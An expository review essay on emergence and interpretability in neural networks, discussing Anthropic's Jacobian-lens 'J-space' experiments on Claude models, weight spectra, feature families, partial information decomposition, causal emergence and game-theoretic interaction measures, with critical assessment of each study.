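*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) describes networks in which the learned part of the spectrum falls off exponentially. In one layer with 128 neurons, about 30 directions contained all the useful information, and restricting the weights to them didn't harm accuracy. If the variation in direction $k$ is proportional to $e^{-k/30}$, it falls by a factor of 2.7 between directions 30 and 60, and by a factor of about 22,000 between directions 300 and 600. In a scale-free spectrum, such as one where the variation is proportional to $1/k$, it halves in both cases, so there is no natural cutoff.

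According to Krakauer and colleagues, Guth and Ménard found that the spectrum changes from exponential to scale-free at the double-descent peak. They regard this as evidence for emergence, because the network appears to gain a different set of basic patterns for representing its data when increasing its size starts to help again. Of the comparisons here, this comes closest to showing that more is different.

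This finding also has the least detail behind it. Krakauer and colleagues cite it as work in preparation and describe it briefly, without giving the network sizes, the dataset or the number of training runs. It concerns a convolutional network, so it doesn't establish that language models change in the same way. The "Rainbow" networks also showed no apparent switch of this kind as they got wider. The number of directions in the exponential part grew with width but approached a finite limit, which looks like a change in degree rather than in kind. Both findings could hold if those networks were all on the same side of the peak, but testing this would require measuring error and spectra together across the whole range of sizes.

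*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* makes a link between spectra and performance more plausible by theoretically deriving a connection between scale-free tails in the weight spectrum and performance on new data for two simplified kinds of shallow network. But the theory varies the amount of training data and the strength of the penalty on large weights, so it doesn't directly explain a change with network size.

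*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) goes further and derives double descent from a phase transition in equations describing training. On one side of the transition, ergodicity breaks down, meaning that training no longer explores all the states available to it in principle. Anderson's sugar molecule is similarly confined, since in practice it never turns into its mirror image. Calling double descent a phase transition doesn't contradict Krakauer and colleagues, because they also require the new phase to have an organisation that permits a new description. The spectrum might supply that description, if the result holds up.

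### Matching one network to another

Even when two suitable models exist, researchers can't directly compare all of their layers. They can compare the first layers of two image networks because both networks receive the same pixels. But each later layer takes input from neurons whose roles depend on random initial weights, so the same feature can have a different direction in each network.

Guth and Ménard deal with this by showing both networks the same images and finding the rotation $A$ that best turns one set of activations into the other. Suppose "fur" is $(1, 0)$ and "wheel" is $(0, 1)$ in one network, while in the other "fur" is $(0, 1)$ and "wheel" is $(-1, 0)$. A quarter turn converts the first pair into the second. It also converts the weights of a neuron that responds to "fur" in the first network, $(1, 0)$, into those of the matching neuron in the second, $(0, 1)$. Without the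 rotation, the two neurons would look unrelated. After aligning networks this way, they found that networks trained on different collections of natural images had learned similar weights well beyond the first few layers.

A rotation works well if both networks represent the same things. If the larger one also represents something new, no rotation of the smaller network's activations will produce it, and the new feature becomes part of the error, along with noise and anything else the method fails to match. The linear maps between Qwen models have the same weakness. These methods are good at finding what two networks share, so researchers who want to establish a difference have to examine the error and show that what the method left unmatched has some effect in the network.

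Sparse dictionaries can in principle identify new features individually, but different dictionaries divide up activations differently. Ge and colleagues used 98,304 features for the model with 160 million parameters and only 32,768 for the one with 6.9 billion. The features' shares of the space added up to about 70% of its dimensions in the smaller model and a lower percentage in the larger one. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger model's smaller dictionary, so it is weak evidence of a difference between the models themselves. A single crosscoder trained on both models would at least give them a common list of features.

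Few families of models allow even this much comparison. Tigges and colleagues considered OLMo, another open family, but some of its saved copies were missing at the time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their most capable models, so outside researchers can't apply these methods to those models. The computing power required limits the comparison further. Tigges and colleagues tested the behaviour of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, but traced circuits only in those with up to 2.8 billion, which is below the 13 billion at which GPT-3 models began to add three-digit numbers.

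## Organisation above the level of single circuits

*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) asked whether neural networks have anything like organs, the larger structures such as hearts that anatomists study as well as cells. Olah took up the question in 2023. In this analogy, most research on circuits had looked only at tiny veins. Olah wanted to build on that work by looking for larger structures that would make a huge model manageable, though he called his ideas extremely speculative.

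### Families and branches

The simplest larger structure he describes is a feature family, a set of features that differ only in some parameter. In image models, the parameter can be orientation, size or hue. InceptionV1's curve detectors are a family, since each responds to a curve at a different angle.

The weights between families follow the same pattern, so a researcher may not have to examine all of them. Suppose eight curve detectors, spaced 45 degrees apart, feed eight detectors in the next layer, giving 64 grids of weights, one for each pair of neurons. If turning both neurons by the same angle just turns the grid between them, the researcher can work out 56 of the grids from the other eight.

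Language models probably have families of features too. Olah mentions neurons that seem to represent a particular token in a particular language. With 1,000 words and 10 languages, there could be 10,000 such features, but anyone who knew the pattern could describe them all with a list of the words and a list of the languages. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes three features that fit this pattern. Judging by their weights, one responds to the idea of water in several languages and to common French words, and promotes the start of "eau", while the other two do the same for "amour" and "jeu". These are only three chosen examples, so they don't show how much of a model has this structure.

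Some image networks have parallel branches, which process the input separately for several layers. Voss and colleagues found that similar neurons gathered in the same branch during training, although nobody had assigned them to it. This branch specialization is closer to an organ than to a single circuit. The effect broke down in later layers, and a designer had to build the branches. However, a small experiment at the end of their article suggested that networks without branches have the same grouping, visible in the connections between neurons.

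Olah suspects that superposition causes the breakdown in later layers. If a network stores unrelated features in the same neurons, as InceptionV1 does with cars and dogs, grouping the neurons mixes up the features. Anyone searching for organs in a language model would therefore have to look among directions in its activations.

### A lens for words the model could produce

Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found such a structure in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare it to the global workspace, part of a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. In that theory, many specialised brain systems work separately, and a small shared channel makes selected information available to all of them. Researchers can test the structural claim without addressing consciousness, by checking whether a small set of representations serves many different circuits while most of the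 model's processing goes on without them.

The researchers started from representations that the model could put into words. To find them, they measured how a small change in the residual stream affects the stream at the end of the network. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

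The derivative is a matrix, known as a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final stream per unit of change in one coordinate at layer $\ell$. The average runs over 1,000 prompts, over every token $t$ in them, and over every token $t'$ from $t$ onwards. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers in fact stopped one layer before the end, because the last layer sometimes added noise.)

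To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result and apply the unembedding $W_U$, the matrix that normally turns the final stream into a score for every token:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position. It also gives each token a direction at each layer, which is the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$.

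Averaging over the prompts separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect on one prompt. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 on all 1,000 prompts and the score of "8" by 2 on the five prompts about legs. The average effect is 0.3 on "spider" and 0.01 on "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the activation, which assumes that directions keep their meaning from layer to layer. It gives mostly noise in earlier layers, but in later layers it recovers much of what the J-lens does, so the findings don't depend entirely on one tool. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to show the final answer instead of the steps before it.

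The researchers define the J-space using these directions. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so nearly any activation is a sum of enough token directions, and a limit on their number is essential. An activation lies in the J-space if

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for token $i$ and $k$ is usually at most 25. For a picture of this, take three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any point is a sum of two of them with positive strengths, so allowing two arrows excludes nothing. Allowing only one leaves three half-lines. The J-space is a much larger version of those half-lines, and the nearest point on it to a given activation is that activation's J-space component.

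### Changing a word inside the model

Most of the tests swap two words. If $V$ holds the directions for both, the researchers read off the activation's coordinates $c$ along them and exchange the two:

$$h \leftarrow h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers and $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The swap leaves the part of the activation outside the span of the two directions unchanged. For example, if "spider" is $(1,0,0)$, "ant" is $(0,1,0)$ and the activation is $(3, 0.5, 2)$, the result is $(0.5, 3, 2)$.

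In the first test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. This result follows partly from how the lens is built, since it picks out directions that make the model say particular words.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is a better test. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The "ant" direction generally promotes the word "ant", so a later part of the model must have used it to look up the number of legs an ant has.

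Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence that the "ant" direction didn't already contain some of the "6" direction. If it had, both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

A model could still represent "spider" in other ways that matter as much. To check, the researchers built a vector for each concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that involved the concept. They split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, then swapped each part separately. They also repeated the remainder swaps while holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from an unaltered run.

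| Part swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five likeliest answers | Two-step questions: new answer likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the naming test, and typically 10–15% in the two-step questions. In the naming test, the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so this comparison shows the J-space's effect for its size better than its effect at normal strength. The last row is stronger evidence. The remainder's effect nearly disappeared when it couldn't alter the J-space, so it must have been working mostly through the J-space.

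The intermediate results of a calculation can appear in order across layers. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers. On Sonnet 4.5, the effect of substituting 63 depended on which step it replaced. Replacing 42 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. Csordás and colleagues found no sign in Llama that problems with more steps use later layers. Each further step in this calculation uses a later layer, but this is only one kind of sum, in a different family of models.

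### Instructions and reuse

The J-space also responds to instructions. In one experiment, the model copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" after an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and later "seven", although the copied sentence didn't change.

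Some of this is priming, because mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept barely helped keep it out. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant worked better, which shows that wording can make a concept either more or less likely to appear there.

Another version shows more clearly that the J-space is separate from other representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "Python" rose in the J-lens, but a probe for the actual programming language, with its J-space component removed, hardly moved. Across four such properties, real examples moved the probes by three to six standard deviations, while instructions to imagine the property moved them by at most about one. An instruction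 can therefore change the label in the J-space without changing how the rest of the activations represent the text.

The J-space can be a shared channel only if different circuits can use the same direction. One test of this used questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way each time changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for every kind of question, one swap would be unlikely to change all four answers.

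But swaps worked best for countries. The full test made 192 swaps across four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions about each. At normal strength, only 76 swaps put the expected answer first, including 42 of the 48 for countries and none of the 48 for number words. At double strength, 101 did. Swaps tended to fail where the original word was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may process small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in the J-space along directions that don't match the number words, in which case the failures would reflect a fault in the lens.

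### What continues without the J-space

A shared channel is interesting only if some processing bypasses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Over eight passages, the word for the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, but the swap changed the model's output only when it had to answer a question about the language or use the language's name to find something else.

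Sometimes information isn't in the J-space until a task requires it. Claude can write text with a fixed line width, which requires some count of the characters in each line. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap designed to raise the count by about 20 had no effect on where lines ended. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F (forty) to S (sixty). So the model has the count in both cases, but uses it through the J-space only when answering questions about it.

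To find out how much depends on the J-space overall, the researchers removed its ten strongest directions at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the direction for any word already among the ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't just block the answer. On ordinary text, most of Sonnet 4.5's predictions changed little. On two-step questions, its accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers.

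The tests covered 14 tasks. Performance barely changed on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding an answer in a passage and picking the odd one out. It fell well below that of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. Performance on grade-school maths dropped less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

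The tasks don't divide neatly into automatic processing and flexible reasoning, which is how Gurnee and colleagues interpret the split. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, a trivia test, both require general knowledge, but only performance on TriviaQA fell. Part of the difference may come from the answer format, since the model chooses from given answers on MMLU but has to produce its own on TriviaQA. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They also suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need it, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found.

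### Layers, capacity and connections

The J-space behaves this way only in part of the network. The researchers place the useful band between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Before this band, the readouts are close to noise. Within it, the same word tends to stay at the top of the list over several tokens, whereas in the last few layers the lens mainly shows the next token.

These boundaries come from the lens, so they might reflect where the lens works rather than where the model changes. One experiment avoids this problem. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers replaced the country's initial vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. They then measured where each layer's activation fell between its values for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, the activation shifted roughly in proportion to $\alpha$.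 From about layer 38 on, it stayed near the value for one country or the other and switched sharply at some value of $\alpha$.

In the brain, a stimulus enters the workspace all at once or not at all. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the workspace theory, objected in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that a draft of the paper didn't establish such a sharp entry in the model. The Anthropic team then added further analyses, including the mixture experiment, which shows a sharp transition at about the right depth. But activations outside the J-space also switched, somewhat later and less sharply, so the change seems to affect the whole stream rather than the J-space in particular.

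Typically, only about 25 token directions in the J-space were active at a time beyond what random directions would give, and together they accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. At the layer where the J-space overlapped most with sparse autoencoder features, about 15% of the features lined up with a few token directions, not counting those that just promote the next word. The other features were mostly for bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

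Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that 25 is far above the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory, and suspected that several tokens often describe one idea. A test with lists supports this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point across the whole band, and one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens shows as many animal names. When the list moved on to another category, the animals disappeared within a few words.

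Two tasks can also interfere with each other. When the model had to concentrate on a concept and do mental arithmetic while copying a sentence, the concept and the arithmetic rarely appeared at the same token. The answer to the sum reached the lens's top five in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only the sum to do. There was no such interference when the model had to concentrate on two concepts without arithmetic.

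The weights give a further reason to treat these directions as special. Gurnee and colleagues measured the size of the next MLP layer's output for a given direction and divided it by the typical size for a random direction. The ratio reached roughly 10 for J-lens directions but stayed near 1 for the directions that individual neurons write to. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a factor of about a hundred in some parts of the network, but this is a different measure, of how many components connect to a direction and how strongly.

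Some attention heads also seem to specialise in carrying J-space content from one token to another. The researchers disabled the 1% of heads in the band that seemed most specialised in this way. When they then injected a concept while the model read the question, the model named that concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling other heads at the same layers didn't lower this rate. On ordinary text, disabling the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the other heads.

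The J-space is probably the closest thing to an organ that anyone has described in a language model, though it has no units of its own. As Dehaene and Naccache note, the brain theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, mostly in particular regions. The J-space consists of directions in the same activations that carry everything else, so nobody could find it by sorting neurons into groups, as Voss and colleagues did with branches. Dehaene and Naccache also note that the brain's workspace sustains its contents through loops, whereas a transformer passes through its layers once per token. They suggest that successive layers may partly substitute for those loops, and the arithmetic example fits this, since its steps follow one another through the layers.

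### What the lens can miss

The J-lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. It shows "prompt injection" as two words and "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried an extension that builds a direction for each of about 12,700 common words from passages where that word would come next. With it, they swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from Russian to German. Using the tokens for the first fragments of the two names didn't work. But the extension sometimes jumps to the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

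The lens also doesn't show how the model relates the words it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". Wattenberg and Viégas raised this problem with the example of the duck and the capybara, and it applies to any method that only lists active features. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who also can't tell whether the early layers lack such content or whether an average over many later layers is too crude to detect it. They haven't found what causes a concept to enter the J-space either.

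In the early part of the band, some sparse autoencoder features had even higher MLP gain than the J-lens directions. The researchers take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the model's real workspace. This is plausible and would explain some of the failed swaps, but it also makes the claim that a workspace exists harder to refute, because any failure can be attributed to the lens instead.

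### Size and open models

No one yet knows whether larger models develop a J-space that smaller ones lack. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they don't know how the J-space changes with model size. The J-space already exists in a pretrained model, before the further training that turns the model into an assistant, but they don't know when in pretraining it appears or whether it appears gradually.

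They do report a few comparisons between Claude models. Swapping the intermediate step in 50 two-step questions gave the new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Control by instruction also tended to improve with model size. But these models differ in more than size, and Anthropic doesn't publish their parameter counts. Haiku's lower success rate could mean that it relies less on a J-space, or just that the lens fits it less well. The Pythia models would allow a fairer comparison.

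Other researchers can now attempt this, because Anthropic released code for the lens and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version for models with public weights. Showing that the lens produces readable words on those models wouldn't by itself replicate the main results, which depend on the swaps, the suppression tests and the measurements of the weights.

### How good a coarse description it is

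The J-space meets Krakauer and colleagues' standard of a short but predictive description fairly well for countries. If the model's J-space contains "China", a researcher can usually predict its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency without knowing how the model arrived at China. The Dallas circuit suggested something similar for a single question. With the J-space, the model uses one variable to answer several questions, and that variable accounts for only a small share of the activations.

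This works for only some behaviour. The same description gives the wrong prediction for how a Spanish passage continues after the language is swapped, and it failed on every number-word swap at normal strength. Physicists have a good idea of when fluid dynamics applies, but nobody yet has a comparable rule for when a task depends on the J-space.

A second weakness is that the J-space doesn't determine its own next state, whereas the bulk quantities of a fluid largely do. When Gurnee and colleagues built attribution graphs with J-lens directions as nodes, most of the influence on the output passed through the part of the activations outside the J-space. In the graph for "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the number 21 shows up already computed, and swapping the 4 or the 17 in the J-space has essentially no effect on the answer. Someone who could see only the J-space could follow much of what the model does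 with 21, but couldn't explain how the model got it.

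## Measuring whether the whole carries more than its parts

Gurnee and colleagues designed their methods for language models, and most of their evidence for the J-space consists of answers that changed when they swapped words. A more general test would be a formula that applies to any network and gives a positive number only when the whole carries something its parts lack. Researchers have borrowed such formulas from information theory, the study of causation and game theory, but each depends on a choice that the mathematics doesn't determine.

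### Information that only a pair carries

Toss two fair coins, and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This is the exclusive OR, or XOR, of the two results. Seeing one coin doesn't help at all in guessing $Y$, but seeing both settles it. Mutual information expresses this in bits. It is the uncertainty about $Y$ minus the uncertainty that remains after learning $X$:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

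Here $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, because 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each coin alone carries 0 bits about $Y$, but the pair carries 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

Usually the parts also carry something on their own, or carry the same thing twice. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), separates these cases. It splits what two sources carry about a target into redundancy (available from either source), unique information (available from only one of them) and synergy (available only from both together):

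$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn}$$

$$I(X_1;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_2$$

The probabilities determine the left-hand sides, but three equations aren't enough to solve for four unknowns. The missing equation has to come from a definition of redundancy. As *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) explains, classical information theory doesn't have one.

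For example, suppose $Y$ is the output of an AND gate that gives 1 only when both coins are heads. Each coin alone carries 0.31 bits about $Y$, and the pair carries 0.81. Subtracting the two single-coin equations from the equation for the pair gives Syn − Red = 0.19. Redundancy can't be negative or exceed 0.31, so the synergy is between 0.19 and 0.50 bits, depending on the definition.

One common definition, minimum mutual information (MMI), sets redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. For the AND gate, this gives 0.50 bits of synergy. If the target is instead a record of both coins, each coin carries 1 bit of the record and the pair carries 2. MMI then gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although the coins have nothing in common and nothing combines them. Williams and Beer's own measure, which compares the sources separately for each value of the target,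 gives the same odd result. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) rejected that measure as not fully satisfactory, and many alternatives have followed. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), some of the requirements behind these alternatives contradict each other, so no definition is best for every purpose.

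The number of pieces also grows very fast, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and nearly 8 million with six. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that one decision-theoretic definition for two sources cannot be extended to more sources without allowing some pieces of Williams and Beer's scheme to be negative.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

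In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) analysed attention heads in pairs, because a language model can have hundreds of them. They had models write 100-token replies to prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to describing how humans might adapt to life underwater. At each token, they recorded the length of every head's output vector. In DeepSeek V2 Lite they used experts instead of heads. Experts are parallel subnetworks, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

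They then decomposed the information that two heads' current activity carries about the activity of both at the next token. This version of PID has 16 pieces, because it distinguishes how the heads carry information before and after the step. The researchers used two of them, information that is synergistic at both times and information that is redundant at both. For each head, they averaged each piece over all pairs that include that head. They then ranked the heads on both averages and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. If a head ranks above 90 others for synergy but only 20 for redundancy, its score is 70.

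In Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite, the average score was highest in the middle layers, which the researchers call a synergistic core, and lower near the input and the output. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce it. A different method gives some support for the low scores near the input. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) found redundancy rather than synergy among trios of heads in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT, an older Google model.

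Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues next switched heads off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The models' next-token probabilities moved further from their original values than when they switched heads off in random order. In a separate test on MATH, a set of competition math problems, they added random noise to a quarter of the heads. Accuracy fell most when the noise was added to the most synergistic heads, and least when it was added to the most redundant.

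The core also mattered in reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The researchers used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of the model's heads. Over five runs of each, updating the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half or the most redundant half. In supervised training on example solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The researchers attribute the contrast to reinforcement learning's stronger effect on generalisation, but the two kinds of training also used different datasets.

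As in Zhang and colleagues' similar experiment, the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so depth could explain some of the difference. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer would be a better test.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Like Zhang and colleagues' score, they ignore the direction of each head's output. Measuring only pairs can also miss synergy among larger groups. If $Y$ records whether an odd number of three coins came up heads, any two of the coins carry 0 bits about $Y$, even though all three determine it.

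The study could also report false synergy. Its methods section names Williams and Beer's redundancy measure, while Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using MMI (Rosas co-wrote both papers). Both measures give positive synergy for a variable that only records the results of two coin flips. Two heads that never interact could look synergistic for much the same reason if their activity tends to stay high or low from one token to the next, because their next state is then nearly a record of their current one.

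Measuring effects on the answer avoids some of these problems. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten GPT-2 heads on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers replaced heads' outputs with averages and measured how much the model's preference for the right name changed. Replacing several of the heads made almost no difference individually but a considerable difference in pairs, so testing one head at a time would have missed them. The strongest synergy was between induction heads and the heads that steer attention away from "John". These heads carry out successive steps of a known circuit, which researchers can already explain from its parts.

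### When a coarser description is more informative

Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence compares descriptions of the same system at different scales. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures each description by its effective information, or EI. An experimenter sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often, and EI is the mutual information between the state that the experimenter set and the state that follows:

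$$EI=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\text{next}\mid \text{set } i)\,\big\|\,\bar P(\text{next})\big)$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average distribution over next states, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. Causal emergence occurs when grouping states raises the EI.

Take four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, the system moves to one of those three at random, and from D it always stays at D. If the experimenter sets all four equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Setting A, B or C leaves $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits and setting D leaves none, so

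$$EI = 2-\tfrac34\log_2 3\approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Grouping A, B and C into one state leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, so setting them equally often gives an EI of 1 bit. If the system has 1,000 states instead of four, and 999 of them move at random among themselves, the fine description's EI falls to about 0.01 bits, but grouping those 999 still gives 1 bit.

Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy line. A sender gets more information through by avoiding signals that the receiver would confuse, and the coarse description likewise doesn't distinguish causes that have the same effect. Grouping can also raise EI in a deterministic system. In Hoel's network of six AND gates, it raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits. Each state fully determines the next, but many different states lead to the same one.

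The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objected that the gain comes entirely from a change in the inputs. Setting A, B, C and D equally often puts the system in the group three quarters of the time, whereas Hoel's calculation for the grouped system puts it there half the time. Applying the same inputs to both descriptions removes the difference:

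| How often the experimenter sets D | Information, four states | Information, after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left with the bottom right. Aaronson argues that someone who knows the exact state can always work out the group, so the exact state can never be worse for prediction.

Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that this misunderstands the theory. The 2016 paper had already argued that the inputs the experimenter chooses reveal a causal structure that was there anyway. Randomised trials work in a similar way, since doctors assign a drug to half the patients however rare it is outside the trial. That justifies setting causes at random, but it doesn't determine which probabilities to use. EI is a reasonable measure of how distinct a description's causes are, but it isn't evidence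 that the coarse description contains information the fine one lacks.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) calls the first version of the theory incomplete, partly because it relies on EI. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), others have kept EI but also require the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a given accuracy, which prevents a grouping from scoring well by discarding too much detail.

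In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured EI in small image and flower classifiers. They fed random noise into a layer's neurons and measured how much information reached the next layer. A single connection carried the most information at a moderate weight, because a very large weight drives the next neuron to its limit whatever the input. During training, EI changed most when the loss was falling fastest, and it was mostly flat once the networks had begun to overfit. The study tracked layers as they learned but didn't compare fine descriptions of the networks with coarse ones.

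Scaling this up would be difficult. The standard version of the image classifier had only 25 inputs and three layers of five or six neurons, yet the researchers used ten million noise samples to measure it. Looking for emergence also requires choosing a grouping in advance or searching for the one with the highest EI, as the survey *Emergence* points out. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten in about 116,000. Noise is also a problem for language models, because random activations would mix many features that never occur together in text. The resulting EI would describe the layer under conditions that never arise in normal use.

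### An output as a sum of combinations

Game theory offers a way to divide a network's output among combinations of its inputs. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, hide some of the inputs, such as words or patches of an image, by replacing them with a baseline value. If $v(T)$ is the output when only the inputs in $T$ are visible, the effect of a combination $S$ is

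$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\big[v(T)-v(\varnothing)\big]$$

This is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, which differs from mutual information. For two inputs it is $v(1,2)-v(1)-v(2)+v(\varnothing)$. Suppose the score for "Austin" is 0 with both "Dallas" and "capital" hidden, 2 with only "Dallas" visible, 1 with only "capital" visible, and 7 with both visible. The words add 2 and 1 on their own, and their combination adds another 4.

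Adding up the effects of all the visible combinations gives back the output exactly, whichever inputs someone hides. But this is true of any function, even a random one, so it isn't evidence about networks. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ combinations, and the substantial claim is that only a few of them have effects much above zero. Ren and colleagues prove a limit on their number under three conditions:

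1. Combinations of more than $M$ inputs have no effect.
2. The average output never falls as more inputs become visible.
3. The average output doesn't fall too steeply as inputs disappear. With $m'$ inputs visible, it is at least $(m'/m)^p$ times its value with $m$ visible, for some constant $p$.

The number of combinations of $k$ inputs whose effect is larger than a threshold $\tau$ then grows no faster than about

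$$\frac{n^{\,p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta|}$$

where $\delta$ is a correction that depends on the network and $\eta$ is the share of the effects left after positive and negative ones cancel. If they cancel almost completely, the limit becomes very weak.

The researchers tested three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words in each. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of these words, about 30 to 50 had effects above 5% of the largest effect. The proven limit was much higher, at about 180 to 290. The second condition failed for 10–15% of the sentences, which had more large effects, about 40 to 80 on average.

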